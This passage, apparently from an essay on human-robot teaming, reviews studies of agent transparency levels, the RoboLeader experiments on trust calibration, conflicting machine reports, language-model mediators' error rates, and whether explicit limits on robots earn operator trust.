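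- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

The levels of explanation are independent, unlike the parts in the theory of situation awareness, where each builds on the one before. A designer can therefore leave a level out. For example, an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

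The model describes one agent, but an operator with a mediator needs to understand two. When the inspection robot stops outside the pump hall, the display could show:

| Level | About the robot | About the mediator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stopped at the pump hall door; next task is gauge 28 | Pump hall closed to robots |
| 2 | No other route to gauge 28 | Two people have signed in to work there |
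| 3 | Will finish its round about 20 minutes late | Will reopen the hall when both have signed out, probably at 11:15 |

The level 1 entry about the mediator is the most useful for preventing misplaced blame, because it shows the operator that a limit made the robot stop. The level 2 entry lets them check whether the limit is right. If they know the crew went home an hour ago, they can correct the mediator's record instead of sending someone to repair the robot.

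### How much reasoning to reveal

Showing people all of a mediator's reasoning could make things worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested how much of RoboLeader's reasoning people should see. Each person guided a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle through a simulated town. In each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Icons on the map showed possible dangers, and messages from a commander confirmed the dangers or reported that they had cleared. This gave people enough information to catch the wrong suggestions, but they also had to look for threats in the camera pictures and answer questions.

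The first experiment had three groups of 20 people. One group received only the suggestion. The second also received the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third received the suggestion, the reason, and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour or six.

The second experiment used 60 new people. This time the map also showed possible dangers on the proposed route, and RoboLeader's explanations included how it had weighed the dangers on both routes. The percentages below are based on each group's average number of mistakes. The trust score runs from 12 to 84.

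| What RoboLeader revealed | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Trust score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: suggestion only | 93% | 54% | 58.6 |
| Experiment 1: with reason | 91% | 19% | 54.4 |
| Experiment 1: with reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2: suggestion only | 69% | 17% | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: with reasons | 68% | 15% | 51.8 |
| Experiment 2: with reasons and age of report | 74% | 25% | 52.0 |

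One way to judge calibration, or how well people tell good advice from bad, is to subtract the share of wrong suggestions they accepted from the share of right ones. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 100. In the first experiment, the group given no reasons scored 39. Giving a reason raised the score to 72, and adding the age of the report lowered it to 50. Both differences in the number of wrong acceptances were statistically significant.

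The best-calibrated group also reported the least trust. Its trust score was significantly lower than that of the group given the most information, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons, and the three groups did not differ reliably overall. An organisation that chose the display people said they trusted most would probably have picked the wrong one.

Wright and colleagues think showing the age of the report did harm because its meaning was ambiguous. People could not tell from the age how confident RoboLeader was and had to decide how much weight to give a four-hour-old report, so many seem to have deferred to the agent. A mediator could avoid the problem by stating what the age means under its own rules, for example that a crew's sign-in is too old to count.

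However, accepting wrong suggestions may have been less careless than it looks. People in the first experiment had been told that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, so accepting a wrong suggestion would only mean a needless detour, while rejecting a right one would leave the convoy heading for a real danger. A cautious person with too much to do could reasonably accept every suggestion. The experiment scored both mistakes equally, so its results don't distinguish this caution from over-reliance.

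In the second experiment, revealing the reasons made no significant difference. Even people who weren't shown the reasons caught most of the wrong suggestions, probably because the map showed them more. But they also turned down nearly a third of the right ones, compared with 7% in the first experiment. People averaged about 13 correct choices out of 18, compared with 14.1 to 15.7 in the first experiment. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 12. The extra information seems to have replaced much of the over-reliance with under-reliance. Comparing two routes is also harder than checking one, which may explain some of the mistakes.

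Wright and colleagues also tried to predict who would over-rely on the agent, using a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. In the second experiment, people whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency chose worse routes, but they rejected more correct suggestions than other people did. If a designer used the questionnaire to decide whom to warn about over-reliance, the warnings could lead those people to reject even more correct suggestions. The result for working memory was more intuitive, since people who did worse on a memory test accepted more wrong suggestions.

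### Complacent or overwhelmed

In the first experiment, people who were given none of the agent's reasons and people who were given the most information both accepted many wrong suggestions, but perhaps for different reasons. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded from participants' eye movements and responses that those without reasons were probably complacent, while those with the most information were more likely to be overwhelmed. Overwhelmed operators need less to read, but complacent operators need a reason to check the agent's advice.

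The workload scores would not have shown this. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment, although people's ratings of their own effort rose with the amount of information. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also links added information to more effort and more complacent behaviour. The simulation may also have hidden part of the burden of reading. People had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and then everything paused until they decided, whereas a real convoy would have kept moving.

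More explanation does not always have this effect. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four displays with icons that could be read at a glance. The displays added the levels of the transparency model one at a time, and then the robot's uncertainty. Trust was highest with all three levels but no uncertainty, and significantly higher than with level 1 alone or levels 1 and 2. People also understood the robot's reasoning better with all three levels than with the first two. Workload did not differ between the displays, and showing uncertainty brought no further benefit.

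The same paper reviews two other experiments in which both trust and performance improved when an agent revealed more. Revealing more did not increase people's workload in the experiment with a planning agent. In the experiment with target-classification software, people took longer to decide and their workload increased.

Icons may be easier to absorb than messages, which would help explain why the supply robot's display did not overload people. The tasks also differed, since the supply robot's users had to keep track of what it was doing, while RoboLeader's users had to accept or reject its suggestions. The higher trust among the supply robot's users is desirable only if the robot was reliable enough to justify it, which a trust rating does not measure. People can also like explanations that do not improve their performance, as they did in Natarajan and colleagues' frozen-lake game.

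None of these experiments directly tests misplaced blame. The 2018 paper calls RoboLeader a mediator between the operator and the robots, but RoboLeader only gave advice. The experiments varied the quality of that advice, not the robots' driving, so people had only one source of error to find. If either the mediator or the robots could be at fault, people would probably find it harder to judge how much to trust each.

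### When the machines disagree

People in Andersson and Othman's study were more likely to take over from a driverless vehicle when a drone contradicted it. Taking over is a sensible precaution, but it does not show which machine is wrong. If the drone's picture is wrong, the operator may trust the vehicle less even though it was driving correctly.

A mediator could help by showing the operator which facts are in dispute and where each came from. If the operator can see that the robot's laser shows an empty hall while the sign-in record lists two people, they can look through a camera or phone the crew. If the warning is only "conflict", they have to guess what is wrong. Over time, the mediator could also record which source turned out to be right, which would give the operator evidence for how much to trust each one.

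### Language models in the middle

A mediator built on a language model makes trust harder to calibrate because its output can look right when it is wrong. In the LTLGuard tests, only about 41% of the small model's well-formed formulas were correct. An operator or program that checked only whether a formula was well formed would accept more wrong formulas than correct ones.

Reliability also changes with the kind of instruction. Based on Claude Opus 5.5's error rates in tests by Schön and colleagues, an operator should expect one or two mistakes in 50 commands to a mine rover, but 13 in 50 sentences with nested conditions. Trust that is well calibrated for the simple commands could be far too high for the nested ones.

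Those tests measured the translators' accuracy, not how much people relied on them. They do show that an operator would have to learn how far to trust the mediator with each kind of instruction. The mediator could make this easier by warning the operator about the kinds of instruction it often gets wrong, whenever one is given. It could also restate every new limit in a fixed form, or mark the closed area on a map, so the operator can check the meaning without reading a formula.

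A system's questions also help the operator judge when to trust it. If it asks when it is unsure and is otherwise correct, as Feng, Zhang and Bansal's system was in a small test, the operator can reasonably relax when it does not ask. If the absence of a question is no sign that the system is correct, the operator has to check everything. The evidence for that check should come from outside the model, for example from a valve sensor that sends its reading directly to the display. A model that both plans and reports, like Google DeepMind's ER 2, can repeat its own mistake in its report.

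People can also rely too little on an intermediary that talks. In Chaffey and colleagues' study, one participant chatted with the spokesperson, which was played by a human, but never took its advice. How readily people talk to an intermediary is therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

### Whether explicit limits earn trust

Bradshaw and colleagues, who developed the KAoS policy system, have argued that explicit bounds on what an autonomous system may do help people trust it. They have a good case, because without bounds an operator has to trust the robot's judgement about everything it could do. If the robot cannot enter a pump hall while a crew is inside, for example, the crew's safety no longer depends on how well the robot steers around people. The operator can then give it more freedom elsewhere.

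However, the operator still needs trust when the robot is bounded, and some of that trust moves from the robot to whatever sets and enforces the limits. The operator has to trust that the rule is right, that the software applies it and that the software has correct information. In Cardigan Bay, a message error let a drone into airspace where it should not have been.

The trial also shows that limits can be explicit to the software without being visible to the operator. The software could check COMPACT's limits formally, but one operator did not notice them taking effect. Limits that operators cannot see give them no reason to trust the robot, and may make a capable robot look weak. The claim is more plausible for limits that operators can see, but the trial is too small to confirm it.

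In the RoboLeader experiments, people who saw the agent's reasons rejected more of its bad advice and, if anything, trusted it less. If visible limits work in the same way, their main benefit may be to help people trust the robot when trust is warranted, whether or not their overall trust goes up. But the experiments tested showing reasons for advice, and showing limits may have a different effect.

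Showing every limit all the time would again give the operator too much information. A mediator could instead tell the operator when a limit has changed what the robot does, and show the rest on request. In the pump hall example, the operator would get five short messages in 100 trips, each naming the mediator as the cause of the stop.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with a simulated robot that sometimes stops because of a limit and sometimes because of a fault. They could show the limits to half of the participants and ask everyone after each stop what caused it. Thirty people who each saw 20 stops would give 600 answers to compare with the true causes. Participants could also rate their trust in the mediator and the robot separately, which would show whether people who blamed the wrong one also trusted the wrong one.
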